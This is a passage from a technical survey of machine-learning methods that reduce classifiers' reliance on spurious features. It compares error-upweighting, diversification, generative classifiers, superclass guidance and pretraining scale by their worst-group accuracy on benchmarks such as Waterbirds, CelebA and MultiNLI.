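Selecting more minority examples doesn't always give a better result either. On CivilComments, the worst group makes up 7% of the held-out data, 51% of the examples with the highest loss, and 24% of those chosen by disagreement with the early copy. Yet selection by loss scores 16 points lower than selection by disagreement. One explanation LaBonte and colleagues offer is that high-loss examples are the hardest or noisiest, while disagreement picks uncertain ones. After training on the high-loss examples from CivilComments and MultiNLI, the last layer still misclassified more than 99% of them, so it could not fit them with the existing representation. On MultiNLI,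 worst-group accuracy rose anyway, so a small change toward fitting these examples was apparently enough to improve it.

Disagreement has another advantage, which LaBonte and colleagues prove for a simplified model. Suppose the final network and the early copy have the same features and differ only in how they divide a fixed total weight between the genuine feature φ_g and the spurious feature φ_s. If their spurious weights are β_1 and β_2, their outputs differ by

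|β_1 − β_2| · |φ_g(x) − φ_s(x)|

The second factor is small when the two features agree and large when they conflict. The networks therefore disagree most on minority examples, whichever network relies more on the spurious feature. Selecting examples by the early copy's errors works only if that copy relies heavily on the spurious feature. That assumption fails on CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy falls as training goes on.

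The proof assumes every label is right and measures disagreement by the total variation distance, the plain difference between probabilities. When SELF used that measure instead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it scored 72.9% on CelebA, below the score for random examples. The theory thus explains why minority examples might stand out, but not the results SELF achieved.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

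Evidential Alignment, the method of Ye and colleagues (not the group behind Freeze then Train), replaces errors with a measure of uncertainty. The last layer outputs a non-negative amount of "evidence" e_k for each of K classes. From this the method computes

S = (e_1 + 1) + … + (e_K + 1)

probability of class k = (e_k + 1)/S

uncertainty u = K/S

The value of u is 1 when there is no evidence for any class, and 0.2 when there are eight units of evidence for one of two classes. The method then refits the last layer on class-balanced data, with a weight of 1 for each example that the first model classified correctly and u for each one it misclassified. Ye and colleagues describe this as upweighting the misclassified examples. But u can't exceed 1, so under the published formula a misclassified example never gets more weight than a correctly classified one. Either the formula contains a mistake,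 or the gains come from something else, such as the class balancing.

Ye and colleagues chose settings by the accuracy of the worst class, which requires no group labels, and report 92.2% on Waterbirds, 84.4% on CelebA, 80.2% on CivilComments and 74.5% on MultiNLI. The Waterbirds result has the same weakness as before, because both stages train on half of the balanced validation set. With only a tenth of that set, it fell to 83.0%. The CelebA result is more persuasive, since the CelebA validation set is as unbalanced as the training set, and class balancing alone gets 73.7% there. Ye and colleagues also claim to beat DFR on MultiNLI, but they compare their result with the 70.8% from LaBonte and colleagues' version of DFR, not the 74.7% that Kirichenko and colleagues had reported.

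*Discovering Latent Groups* keeps the error sets as part of the finished classifier. After a first round of training, the method splits each class into an "easy" branch for the examples the network got right and a "hard" branch for the rest. The network then learns to predict the branch together with the class, so a user can see which predictions came from a hard branch. The branches can split again in later rounds, until a criterion that needs no group labels stops the process. The hard branches collected 82% of the landbirds on water and 73% of the blond men, but these percentages don't show how many ordinary examples ended up there too. Garg and colleagues describe the resulting worst-group accuracy as competitive.

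Garg and colleagues prove that two classifiers, each suited to one branch, can have a lower worst-case error than any single classifier. In a Gaussian example meant to resemble Waterbirds, the difference is 14.6 points. That comparison lets each classifier handle only its own branch, but at test time the network has to guess which branch an image belongs to, so the real benefit will be smaller.

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the data using distances instead of errors. It averages the representations of each class into a "prototype" and computes a margin for every example, which is its similarity to its own class's prototype minus its similarity to the closest other one. Examples below the median margin form one environment and those above it form another, and training continues with an IRM-type penalty. Half of the Waterbirds data is ten times as many images as the 240 exceptions.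 Even if all the exceptions fall below the median, the background still predicts the correct class for 90% of that environment, so the two environments differ only mildly.

ProME then freezes several saved versions of the network, fits a new last layer to each on group-balanced validation data, and keeps the best one. Wang and colleagues report an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best alternative with the same access to group labels. ProME is at level 2, alongside DFR, because it uses group labels, although it learns the representation from class labels only. Comparing the saved networks after refitting is useful because a network with a low score before refitting may still have the best representation.

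SAGE looks for clusters of similar images, not errors. It has four steps.

1. Represent the training images with CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned pictures, and cluster them within each class.
2. Fine-tune Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, so that each cluster has its own word in the prompt.
3. Generate as many new images as the training set has, mostly from rare clusters, and train a classifier on the real and generated images together.
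4. Generate a small set with equal numbers from each group of similar clusters, and use it to refit the last layer as in DFR.

Worst-group accuracy rises from 73.2% to 89.5% on Waterbirds, from 44.6% to 85.7% on CelebA, and from 64.2% to 79.1% on MetaShift, a set of cats and dogs photographed with different objects. Most of the gain on Waterbirds and CelebA comes from the last step. On CelebA, the generated training images alone raise worst-group accuracy to 49.8%, while refitting the original network's last layer on the small generated set raises it to up to 82.6%.

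The clusters match the spurious feature well on CelebA, where 98% of images share the most common gender of their cluster. The figure for Waterbirds is 94%, which is less impressive because a single cluster per class would already give 86%. SAGE uses no validation images, but some of its settings differ between datasets, and Luo and colleagues give no rule for choosing them. On MetaShift, refitting the last layer of the original network gave anything from 62.6% to 73.4%, depending on the number of generated images per cluster group.

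### The results by level of annotation

The table lists worst-group accuracies from the papers above. The levels are those of human information defined at the beginning, from 1 (group labels on all training data) to 5 (class labels only). CivilComments is omitted because JTT and CnC used its sixteen-group version, while most of the other methods used the four-group version.

| Method | Level | Fits weights on validation data | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
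|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 1 | no | 90.7% | 90.6% | 73.5% |
| DFR | 2 | yes | 92.4% | 87.0% | 70.8% |
| LfF | 3 | no | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% |
| JTT | 3 | no | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| CnC | 3 | no | 88.5% | 88.8% | – |
| AFR | 3 | no | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% |
| SELF, disagreement with early copy | 3 | yes | 93.0% | 83.9% | 70.7% |
| LfF, tuned without group labels | 5 | no | – | 24.4% | – |
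| JTT, tuned without group labels | 5 | no | – | 40.6% | – |
| BAM | 5 | no | 89.1% | 80.1% | 70.8% |
| New last layer on 5% of training data, classes balanced | 5 | no | 72.4% | 74.1% | 64.4% |
| New last layer on validation data, classes balanced | 5 | yes | 92.6% | 73.7% | 64.7% |
| Evidential Alignment | 5 | yes | 92.2% | 84.4% | 74.5% |
| SAGE | 5, plus CLIP and an image generator | no | 89.5% | 85.7% | – |

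Differences of a few points mean little, because when other researchers reran JTT, it scored 75.6% on CelebA and 67.5% on MultiNLI, both more than five points below the original results.

On Waterbirds, every method that fits weights on the validation data scores between 92% and 93%, however it picks its examples, so these scores mainly reflect the balanced validation set. BAM and SAGE reach 89% without that set. On CelebA, Evidential Alignment and SAGE come within three points of DFR using only class labels, and both beat most of the methods that tune with group labels. CnC has the best result among the first four methods, 88.8%, but still depends on group labels for tuning.

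### Mislabelled examples, other errors and perfect correlations

Wrong labels are a serious problem for any method that upweights errors. Suppose, varying the earlier example, that a network can always recognise the bird, the background matches the bird in 95% of images, and 5% of labels are wrong at random. A first model that follows the background misclassifies the correctly labelled minority images, which are 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75% of the data. Its predictions also disagree with the labels of the mislabelled majority images, another 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75%. Half of the error set is therefore mislabelled.

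If the errors now get 19 times the weight, the ideal factor without label noise, the correctly labelled majority images have a total weight of 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and the mislabelled ones have 19 × 0.0475 = 0.9025. For a waterbird on water, the labels "waterbird" and "landbird" then have equal weight, and with any larger factor, predicting "landbird" would give a lower loss. The model would still classify minority images correctly. Choosing the factor by worst-group accuracy on clean validation data would prevent the damage, so group-labelled validation data are more useful when the training labels are noisy.

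A first model can also err because some examples are hard, because a class is rare, or because it relies on the genuine feature. On the swapped digits task, where a model with standard training already relied mostly on the genuine feature, LfF made the result worse. The problem was milder for skin lesions, where the hard branches that Garg and colleagues found contained only 47% of the benign lesions without a coloured patch, which a classifier relying on patches should get wrong.

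If the correlation is perfect, no training example breaks it and the first model's errors have nothing to do with the spurious feature. LaBonte and colleagues name this as a limit of their own methods. MetaShift tests this case. In training, cats appear only with sofas and beds and dogs only with benches and bikes, and all test images show the animals with shelves. Even with group-labelled validation data, JTT scores 64.6% on the worst group, compared with 64.2% for standard training.

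SAGE reached 79.1% on MetaShift even though its clusters matched the furniture in only 72% of images. Luo and colleagues therefore suggest that extra images from rare clusters are useful even when the clusters don't correspond to the spurious feature. SAGE also uses CLIP and Stable Diffusion, which had already learned from captioned pictures outside the training set what cats and dogs look like in many other places.

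## Can the training objective itself favour genuine features?

Upweighting the examples that break a spurious correlation can't help if the training set has no such examples. Another approach is to change the training procedure so that the network learns more than the easiest feature. The impossibility result means that choosing which of the learned features to use for prediction still requires information beyond the inputs and labels.

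### Penalising large logits

Pezeshki and colleagues proposed spectral decoupling as a remedy for gradient starvation. It adds a penalty on the squared logit:

minimise: average of [ln(1 + exp(−y·f(x))) + (λ/2)·f(x)²]

With the ordinary loss, a strong feature can keep lowering the loss by making large logits larger. With the penalty, the network does best when its logits are moderate and similar in size on all examples, so a weaker feature becomes useful wherever the strong one leaves the logit too small. In their example with points in a plane, the points near the gap have small logits when the network uses only the horizontal coordinate. With the penalty, the network learned the curved boundary that uses both coordinates. They also report a large gain in worst-group accuracy on CelebA.

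The method assumes that the strong feature separates some examples better than others. In the earlier example with perfectly reliable features of scale 4 and 1, every example has a logit of the same size. The penalty then slows the growth of both weights by the same factor, and the genuine feature still supplies one seventeenth of the logit.

In the example where the spurious feature is 95% reliable and the genuine one 90%, the penalty shifts the balance further toward the spurious feature. At λ = 0.1, the best weights fall from 2.94 to 1.06 for the spurious feature and from 2.20 to 0.55 for the genuine one. When the two features conflict, the spurious one is right 68% of the time, so the best logit agrees with it at any λ. Spectral decoupling can keep a network learning a weaker feature, but it can't make the network rely more on a less reliable one. It requires only class labels and a way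 to choose λ.

### Predictors that must disagree

Diversification methods postpone the choice between features. DivDis, from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2023), and the method of *Agree to Disagree* (2022) train several predictors that all fit the labelled data but make different predictions on unlabelled data from a different distribution. For example, if shape and colour both match every training label but appear in all combinations in the unlabelled images, one predictor can rely on shape and another on colour.

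DivDis fits several last layers to one representation and penalises the mutual information between their predictions on the unlabelled data. This is zero when one predictor's answer gives no clue to another's. *Agree to Disagree* trains its predictors one after another. For two classes, it adds this loss on each unlabelled example:

−ln[p_1(x)·(1 − p_2(x)) + (1 − p_1(x))·p_2(x)]

Here p_1 and p_2 are the probabilities that the two predictors give to the same class. The loss is 1.71 if both give 90%, and 0.20 if one gives 90% and the other 10%.

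The two penalties suit different data. If shape and colour are independent in the unlabelled images, a shape predictor and a colour predictor agree on half of them. Their mutual information is then zero, so DivDis does not penalise them, but the other loss still penalises their agreement. That loss is better suited to data in which the two features conflict in nearly every unlabelled image. Neither method can separate the features if the unlabelled data have the same perfect correlation as the training data. Both therefore need images from a source where the correlation is weaker, although these images do not have to be labelled.

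Disagreement also doesn't guarantee that any predictor uses a genuine feature, since one might rely on water in the background and another on sky. With DivDis, a person can label a few of the images on which the predictors disagree most, to choose between them. As in the earlier digit example, a single label from outside the training distribution can be enough to decide between shape and colour.

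### Hiding what the network relied on

*MaskTune* (2022) tries to make a single network learn an alternative feature, without extra data. After standard training, it uses heatmaps to find the region of each training image that most affected the network's prediction, masks that region, and briefly trains the network on the masked images. A network that relied on the lake then has to use the bird instead. The paper reports better worst-group accuracy than standard training on Waterbirds and CelebA.

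The method needs no group labels to build its masks, but it assumes that the region the network used most is spurious and that the genuine feature lies elsewhere in the image. If the network already relied on the bird, masking hides the bird and trains the network on the background. If the two features share pixels, as shape and colour do in a coloured digit, masking hides both.

### How much of each feature standard training acquires

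Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, who are not the group behind SCILL, analyse how fast the two kinds of feature grow. In their model, one patch of the input is noise and the other is

y·R(α)·v_1 + y·R(β_e)·v_2

where v_1 and v_2 are the directions of the genuine and the spurious feature, and R(δ) is −1 with probability δ and +1 otherwise. The genuine feature is therefore wrong with probability α in every environment, while the spurious feature's error rate β_e varies between environments.

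The theorem covers a two-layer convolutional network with no nonlinearity. At each step, the network's response to each feature grows in proportion to

genuine: average of R(α)·r(x)

spurious: average of R(β_e)·r(x)

where r(x) is again the probability given to the wrong label. Chen and colleagues prove that if both features are right more often than not and the spurious one is more reliable on average, the network acquires both, but the spurious one grows more at every step.

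Their simulation uses α = 0.25 and two environments with β = 0.1 and 0.2. At the start r(x) is about 0.5, so the two growth rates are proportional to 0.25 and 0.35. Growth stops when the genuine feature contributes ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 to the logit and the spurious one contributes ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. The genuine feature starts growing at 71% of the spurious feature's rate and ends with 63% of its strength. Like the predictor in the two-feature example, the resulting predictor follows the spurious feature whenever the two features disagree.

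The analysis leaves out differences in difficulty, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. For nonlinear networks, their argument covers only the early stage of training.

They also analyse how IRM affects these features. A network trained from random weights with a very strong IRM penalty learns almost nothing about either feature. After enough standard training, the next IRM step strengthens the genuine feature and weakens the spurious one. But if the network has barely learned the genuine feature during standard training, the IRM step weakens it further. So in this model, IRM can favour a genuine feature that the network has already learned, but can't make the network learn a missing one.

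### Feature-augmented training

They therefore developed feature-augmented training (FeAT) to give the network more features before IRM or a similar method selects among them.

1. Train the network on all the data for a limited time.
2. Put the training examples that it classifies correctly in a retention set and the others in an augmentation set.
3. Attach a new last layer and train it together with the representation on the objective below.
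4. Split the data again and repeat, until the network stops finding new features. Then average the last layers.

minimise: (largest loss of the new last layer on any augmentation set) + λ · (sum of the old last layers' losses on their retention sets)

The first term trains the representation to fit examples that it could not fit before, and the second keeps the earlier features usable. Like Just Train Twice, FeAT sorts examples by their errors, but it uses the resulting sets to enrich the representation. The experiments used a lighter version that stores only the latest sets and the last layer from the previous round.

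On coloured digits, where shape is right 75% of the time and colour 85% on average, the rounds went as follows.

| Round | Training accuracy | Accuracy on the retention set | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.1% | – | 11.1% |
| 2 | 71.9% | 88.1% | 70.6% |
| 3 | 84.9% | 43.8% | 10.1% |

The network apparently learns colour in the first round, shape in the second, and colour again in the third. The drop in accuracy on the retention set shows that training should stop after the second round, and detecting the drop doesn't require group labels.

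The richer representation doesn't determine which feature the final predictor uses. When Chen and colleagues froze it and fitted a last layer in the standard way, test accuracy was only 17.3%, compared with 12.4% for an ordinary representation. With IRM, which uses environment labels, accuracy was 70.6% for the richer representation and 59.8% for the ordinary one, while an oracle reached 72.0%. In a variant where shape is the more reliable feature, IRM reached 82.3% with FeAT and 73.8% without it, so FeAT can help even when standard training already favours the genuine feature.

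Evidence from natural data is weaker. On CivilComments, standard training scored 68.1% on the worst group when it started from FeAT's representation and 55.5% when it started from an ordinary one. But DFR scored 77.3% with either representation, so the genuine feature had not become more decodable. Across the five *WILDS* datasets where Chen and colleagues ran this test, FeAT raised the DFR score by at most 1.6 points. The CivilComments gain more likely came from how the network weighted its features, or from the spurious feature becoming slightly less decodable.

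### Classifying with a model of the inputs

The methods so far train a network to predict the label from the input. A generative classifier instead learns what inputs of each class look like. It learns p(x | y), the probability of input x given class y, and classifies with Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y)·p(y) / p(x)

Since p(x) is the same for every class, the classifier picks the class with the highest p(x | y)·p(y).

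Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built such classifiers from the two usual kinds of generative model. For images they trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures. It receives a noisy image and a class, and predicts the noise. To classify an image, one adds random noise to it many times and compares the prediction errors under each class:

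log p(x | y) ≈ −(average of ‖predicted noise given y − actual noise‖²)

If the network removes the noise better when given the label "waterbird" than when given "landbird", the prediction is "waterbird". For text, the classifier is a language model trained on comments that each begin with a class marker. Its log-probabilities for the words, given the class and the preceding words, add up to log p(x | y).

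A label holds little information, so one easy cue can predict it confidently, after which r(x) is close to zero and learning stalls. An image holds far more information, so a model that predicts the lake perfectly still has a high loss on the bird until it learns to predict the bird too. Li and colleagues checked this on CivilComments by measuring the size of the gradient on individual examples. In the ordinary classifier, the gradient soon vanished for majority examples and later shrank for minority examples as well. In the generative classifier, it was similar for both groups and rose slightly during training.

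Modelling the whole input does not alone make the classifier rely on the genuine feature. Suppose, in the two-feature example, that the spurious feature points to class +1 and the genuine one to −1. A perfect generative model gives this input a probability of 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 under class +1 and 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 under class −1, so it predicts +1 with 68% confidence, as standard training does. With unlimited data and perfect models, generative and standard training always give the same predictions. Any advantage must come from how networks learn from limited data, and requires the genuine feature, once learned, to be more reliable than the spurious one.

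### Benchmark results for generative classifiers

Li and colleagues trained every classifier from random weights and chose settings by class-balanced accuracy on data like the training data. They used no group labels, so all the results are at level 5. Each cell below gives accuracy on data like the training data, then worst-group accuracy. For Camelyon17 (microscope slides of cells), the second figure is instead accuracy on slides from a new hospital. FMoW is a set of satellite images.

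| Test set | Standard training | Just Train Twice | Balanced classes | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% / 32.2% | 88.1% / 32.9% | 90.8% / 31.6% | 96.8% / 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% / 50.5% | 91.9% / 42.1% | 94.1% / 68.9% | 91.2% / 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% / 78.3% | 88.1% / 65.8% | 95.2% / 78.3% | 98.3% / 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% / 27.5% | 52.1% / 31.8% | 39.3% / 26.1% | 62.8% / 35.8% |
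| CivilComments | 90.6% / 53.3% | 89.2% / 55.6% | 90.1% / 58.1% | 79.8% / 61.4% |

The generative classifier has the best second figure on every test set, but the gains don't all mean the same thing. On Waterbirds and FMoW, it is better on both measures and its results lie on the same trend line as those of ordinary classifiers, so it may just have learned more from the same images. On CelebA, its lead over balanced classes is only half a point. On CivilComments, its accuracy on ordinary data falls by more than ten points, so it may just be labelling more comments as toxic.

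The Waterbirds result is the most striking, since ordinary networks do so badly there without ImageNet pretraining. But the diffusion model didn't start entirely from scratch. It works on compressed images, and the network that compresses them had been trained on other pictures. When Li and colleagues replaced that network with a principal component analysis of the training images, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, which is still almost twice the score of standard training. On Camelyon17 it rose from 90.8% to 93.8%, so they conclude that the pretrained network doesn't consistently help, though it evidently does on Waterbirds.

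Two other explanations for the generative classifiers' advantage have less support. One is model size. The diffusion model has 395 million parameters and the smallest ordinary image network has 26 million, but larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds, and on CivilComments the generative model was the smaller one. The other is that learning to predict text improves a classifier's features in general. To test this, Li and colleagues moved the class marker to the end of each comment, so that the same network learned to model the comment first and then to predict its class. Worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% without the text modelling and 61.4% for the generative classifier. The benefit therefore depends on modelling the input *given* the class.

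### What generative classifiers cost, and when they fail

Training takes two to three days on a single graphics card. Classification is the computationally demanding part, because the diffusion model has to process 100 noisy copies of each image for each class. Each Waterbirds image therefore takes 200 passes through the network, compared with one for an ordinary classifier. On FMoW, which has 62 classes, the first stage alone takes 6,200 passes, and a second stage then compares the five best classes more closely. Li and colleagues call the amount of computation "currently impractically high". The text version needs only one pass per class.

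To find out when the advantage disappears, they compared two linear methods, linear discriminant analysis (LDA) and logistic regression, on artificial data. LDA is the generative method and models each class as a Gaussian, with the same covariance for both. The genuine feature has mean y, the label, and standard deviation σ. The spurious feature is +B or −B, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. Another 1,024 inputs are noise. At σ = 0.15, the genuine feature alone separates the classes, and LDA put almost no weight on the spurious feature after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. At σ = 0.6, LDA did consistently worse than logistic regression, both overall and on the minority group.

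One can see why by working out the LDA predictor for unlimited data:

log-odds = 2·(genuine feature)/σ² + 4.44·(sign of the spurious feature)

The size B cancels, so a conspicuous spurious feature gains no advantage from its size, unlike in gradient training. A typical genuine value contributes 89 at σ = 0.15 but 5.6 at σ = 0.6. At σ = 0.6, LDA classifies 63% of minority examples correctly. The correct weight on the spurious sign, ln 9 = 2.20, would give 84%, and ignoring that feature would give 95%. LDA doubles the correct weight because it treats a two-valued feature as Gaussian. A poor model of the inputs can therefore increase reliance on a spurious feature.

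Generative classification did better than logistic regression when the noise inputs had high variance, because logistic regression then used them to memorise examples, and worse when their variance was low. Large generative models can also overfit. On Camelyon17, a diffusion model did significantly better at the new hospital than one 5.5 times its size.

### Superclass guidance

If every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land, the images and labels fit two tasks equally well, classifying birds and classifying backgrounds. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) specifies the intended task with a word for the superclass, a category that includes all the classes in the task. In this example, theword is "bird".

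Their method, SupER, gets its guidance from CLIP, the network pretrained on captioned pictures.

1. Give CLIP a prompt such as "a bird" and compute a heatmap M of the regions in each training image that match it.
2. Train an encoder whose representation has two parts, one for features related to the superclass and one for the rest. A reconstruction loss encourages its entries to capture independent properties of the image.
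3. Train a separate classifier on each part, and compute heatmaps A_rel and A_irr of the regions that each one uses.
4. Add the penalty ‖M − A_rel‖² + ‖(1 − M) − A_irr‖², which pushes one classifier toward the bird and the other toward everything else.
5. At test time, use only the classifier for the superclass.

Penalizing this classifier's squared weights spreads the weight over many features of the bird. Liu and colleagues justify this with a linear model in which feature correlations from training vanish at test time. In that model, the classifier should drop any feature known to lie outside the superclass. If it is uncertain which of two features inside the superclass determines the label, using both gives the smallest worst-case error, given enough data.

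The table gives worst-group accuracy. The MetaShift column is for the hardest of four versions, in which the training dogs appear with boats and surfboards. In SpuCo Dogs, the task is to classify dogs as small or big, and the spurious feature is whether the background is indoors or outdoors.

| Method | Waterbirds, 95% correlation | Waterbirds, 100% correlation | MetaShift | SpuCo Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
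| Standard training | 64.9% | 46.4% | 52.6% | 54.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.4% | 61.3% | 53.0% | 50.4% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 86.5% | 62.1% | 49.6% | 65.6% |
| Group DRO | 87.2% | 56.5% | – | 83.8% |
| DFR | 89.7% | 48.2% | – | 71.3% |
| SupER | 84.4% | 79.7% | 71.4% | 69.7% |

At 95% correlation, SupER has no advantage over methods that upweight errors, but it leads by more than 17 points at 100%, where no training image breaks the correlation. It comes within about three points of a network that Liu and colleagues trained and tested on the birds alone (83.0%). CLIP can't have supplied the classification, as it scores only 47.9% on the 100% version without further training and 48.8% after fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues got 89.9% with DFR after a main training run without minority examples, so DFR's low score here doesn't mean that the ordinary representation lacked information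 about the bird.

### Is the prompt a form of annotation?

SupER needs no group labels on training images, but it does need a prompt such as "a bird". The prompt specifies what the class is about, which is the same kind of information as people's judgements about ImageNet features. CLIP can turn the prompt into a rough mask for every image because it was trained on pictures that people had already captioned. In effect the method is at level 4, with one phrase per dataset in place of ten judgements per class.

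Accuracy depends on the choice of phrase. Replacing "bird" with "animal" lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 29.2 points at 95% correlation and by 44.8 points at 100%, even though birds are the only animals in the task. Replacing it with "waterfowl", which leaves out the landbirds, lowered it by less than a point. Liu and colleagues also used a language model to generate the superclass from the class names. The output was "bird" for Waterbirds but "animal" for MetaShift, where "animal" scores 6.3 points below "a cat or a dog" on the hardest version. Automating the step still requires meaningful class names, which a dataset labelled 0 and 1 doesn't have.

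The published results use more information than the prompt provides. Liu and colleagues stopped training when worst-group accuracy on the validation set peaked, which puts the scores at level 3 as well. They describe this as a way to compare methods fairly, not as something SupER requires, but they don't show how SupER performs without it. For MetaShift, the validation images come from the test set, so they show cats and dogs with shelves, a setting that never occurs in training. The weight on the heatmap penalty also ranges from 1 to 80 across datasets.

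The guidance can only separate features of the superclass from features outside it. Gender and age are features of the superclass "human", just as hair colour is, so the prompt can't be used to mark them as spurious. On a set of faces where age matches gender in 99.5% of training images, SupER scored 62.8% on images where the two don't match, compared with 57.0% for standard training and 63.1% for Correct-n-Contrast. On CelebA, Liu and colleagues report results only for SupER combined with Just Train Twice. The combination raised worst-group accuracy from 80.7% to 83.8%.

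### Easier and harder genuine features

When the genuine feature is easy to learn, standard training usually learns it, so an objective that encourages more features helps little. On CelebA, where hair colour is easy to learn, the generative classifier reached 69.4%, well below the 85.0% that an ordinary network trained from random weights reached with DFR. Methods that steer a network away from the feature it used first can do harm in such cases, because that feature may be the genuine one.

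The objective matters more when the genuine feature is harder to learn. On Waterbirds, the generative classifier scored higher than the 53.9% DFR reached with an ordinary network without pretraining, whichever way the images were compressed. FeAT is also designed for this case, but it works only if the first round of training leaves some errors. That round therefore has to stop before the network memorises the exceptions, as Shah and colleagues' networks apparently did.

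Modelling the inputs keeps an easy feature from using up the gradient, but for some genuine features there is hardly any gradient to begin with, whether the model is generative or an ordinary classifier. For example, suppose the label is the parity of ten inputs, each +1 or −1, and a generative model predicts the inputs one after another given the label. The first nine look random whatever the class. Only the tenth depends on the label, and to predict it the model has to multiply the label by all nine others.

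## Do larger pretrained models rely less on spurious features?

Most people who train a classifier start from a pretrained network, and these networks keep getting larger and their training data broader. This growth alone might shift reliance toward genuine features, without special objectives or group labels. A larger network could give the genuine feature more weight in its own output, or it could just represent the feature better, which helps only if someone then fits a new last layer.

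### Better representations, but not always better outputs

Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks each on Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 each on the satellite images (FMoW) and the chest X-rays, varying the architecture and the pretraining. They compared each network's mean accuracy with its worst-group accuracy after DFR. The two rose together roughly linearly on every test set except the X-rays, so networks that did better on ordinary data also tended to have more decodable genuine features. The best results came from ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet-22k (another name for ImageNet-21k).

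| Test set | ResNet-50 with new last layer | ConvNeXt with new last layer | ConvNeXt size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.1% | 97.2% | Large |
| CelebA | 89.4% | 92.2% | Large |
| FMoW | 41.6% | 50.6% | Small |

These scores measure what the networks represent. On Waterbirds, the larger networks' predictions improved too. With its original last layer, ConvNeXt Large scored 88.9% on the worst group, compared with 68.8% for the ResNet-50. On CelebA, the highest worst-group score before DFR was only 51%, from a ResNet-101 with a mean accuracy of 95.45%. A ConvNeXt XLarge did worse on the worst group despite a higher mean accuracy of 96.2%. So on CelebA, larger networks represented hair colour better but did not classify blond men much better before DFR.

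Architecture seems to matter less than pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues saw no qualitative difference between vision transformers and convolutional networks. Their ConvNeXt Large came within half a point of the 89.3% that a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-22k had earlier scored on Waterbirds, a result that had seemed to favor transformers.

### What the pretraining supplies

On Waterbirds, nearly all of the performance comes from pretraining. With ImageNet-22k pretraining alone, a new last layer on ConvNeXt Large scored 94.0%, and training the network on Waterbirds first raised this only to 94.3%. ImageNet-22k's classes include many of the Waterbirds species. The 97.2% in the table comes from a version also fine-tuned on ordinary ImageNet. On CelebA, a pretrained ConvNeXt XLarge reached 88.3% without any training on the task, about four points below the best trained network.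 Training on CelebA also made gender, the spurious feature, harder to decode from many of the networks. Training on the satellite images or Waterbirds had no consistent effect on how easily the spurious feature could be decoded.

Izmailov and colleagues compared ImageNet pretraining that uses class labels with three self-supervised methods, DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn without labels by giving altered copies of the same image similar representations. They used a ResNet-50 throughout and found that pretraining with labels worked best, but that the self-supervised methods were highly competitive. A network that started from random weights did much worse on both the satellite images and Waterbirds. The comparison dates from 2022 and all the pretraining used ImageNet, so it is weak evidence about self-supervised models trained on much larger collections.

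Regularisation had smaller and less consistent effects on the representation. Weight decay clearly helped only on the satellite images. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image, was the best data augmentation on every test set, but training without augmentation was competitive on all but the X-rays. MixUp, which blends different images, lowered accuracy in the worst satellite region from 42% without augmentation to 30%.

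Erasing random blocks of the image hurt performance on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a block is more likely to cover the whole bird than the whole background, so the network learns more about the background. Their measurements barely support this. The background could be decoded with 91.8% accuracy with erasing and 91.4% without it, a difference within the variation between runs.

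### Larger networks need the right class balancing

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, measured worst-group accuracy without refitting the last layer. They fine-tuned pretrained networks of 3.4 to 101 million parameters, using ConvNeXt-V2 for images and BERT for text. Larger networks generally did better on the worst group, but only if the classes were balanced with a suitable method. Accuracy on that group rose by up to 12 points among networks that fitted the training set perfectly and by up to 40 points among those that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, increasing size either made no difference or lowered worst-group accuracy, with the largest drop on CivilComments.

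They compared three ways to balance the classes:

- Subsetting discards examples at random until every class is as small as the smallest one.
- Upsampling keeps all the data but draws examples from each class equally often.
- Upweighting multiplies the loss on the smaller class by the ratio of the class sizes.

Upsampling and upweighting have the same effect on average. On CelebA and CivilComments, both lost their advantage over unbalanced training during long runs. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. On CelebA, non-blond people outnumber blond people by 5.71 to 1, so upsampling shows the network each blond man 5.71 times as often as each non-blond person. The network can then memorise the 1,387 blond men without learning to recognise new ones. This also explains a puzzling result in the 2023 work on last-layer retraining, where worst-group accuracy fell during training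 on both datasets. Using early errors to find minority examples, as Just Train Twice does, may therefore work only with suitable class balancing.

Subsetting avoids the repetition, but it can discard examples from minority groups. On CelebA, it keeps every blond man and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. On Waterbirds, it cuts landbirds, the larger class, to the size of the smaller class. This leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water, and worst-group accuracy falls.

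LaBonte and colleagues therefore also tried a mixture, which discards only part of the larger class and then upsamples the smaller one. The mixture did best on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%), while subsetting remained best on CelebA (74.1%). Selecting the method with the highest worst-class accuracy gave the same choice on all three datasets, so these results can be reached with only class labels. The CelebA result is still far below the 87% or more that DFR reaches with group labels. As with class balancing in the last layer, some of the gain may come from predicting the rare class more often, with no change in reliance on gender.

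Even with balanced classes, the groups differ in how widely their representations spread. LaBonte and colleagues computed the covariance matrix of the representation for each group and took its largest eigenvalue, λ_1, which is the variance in the direction where the group's examples differ most. For each class y they then compared the two groups:

ρ(y) = λ_1(minority group in class y) / λ_1(majority group in class y)

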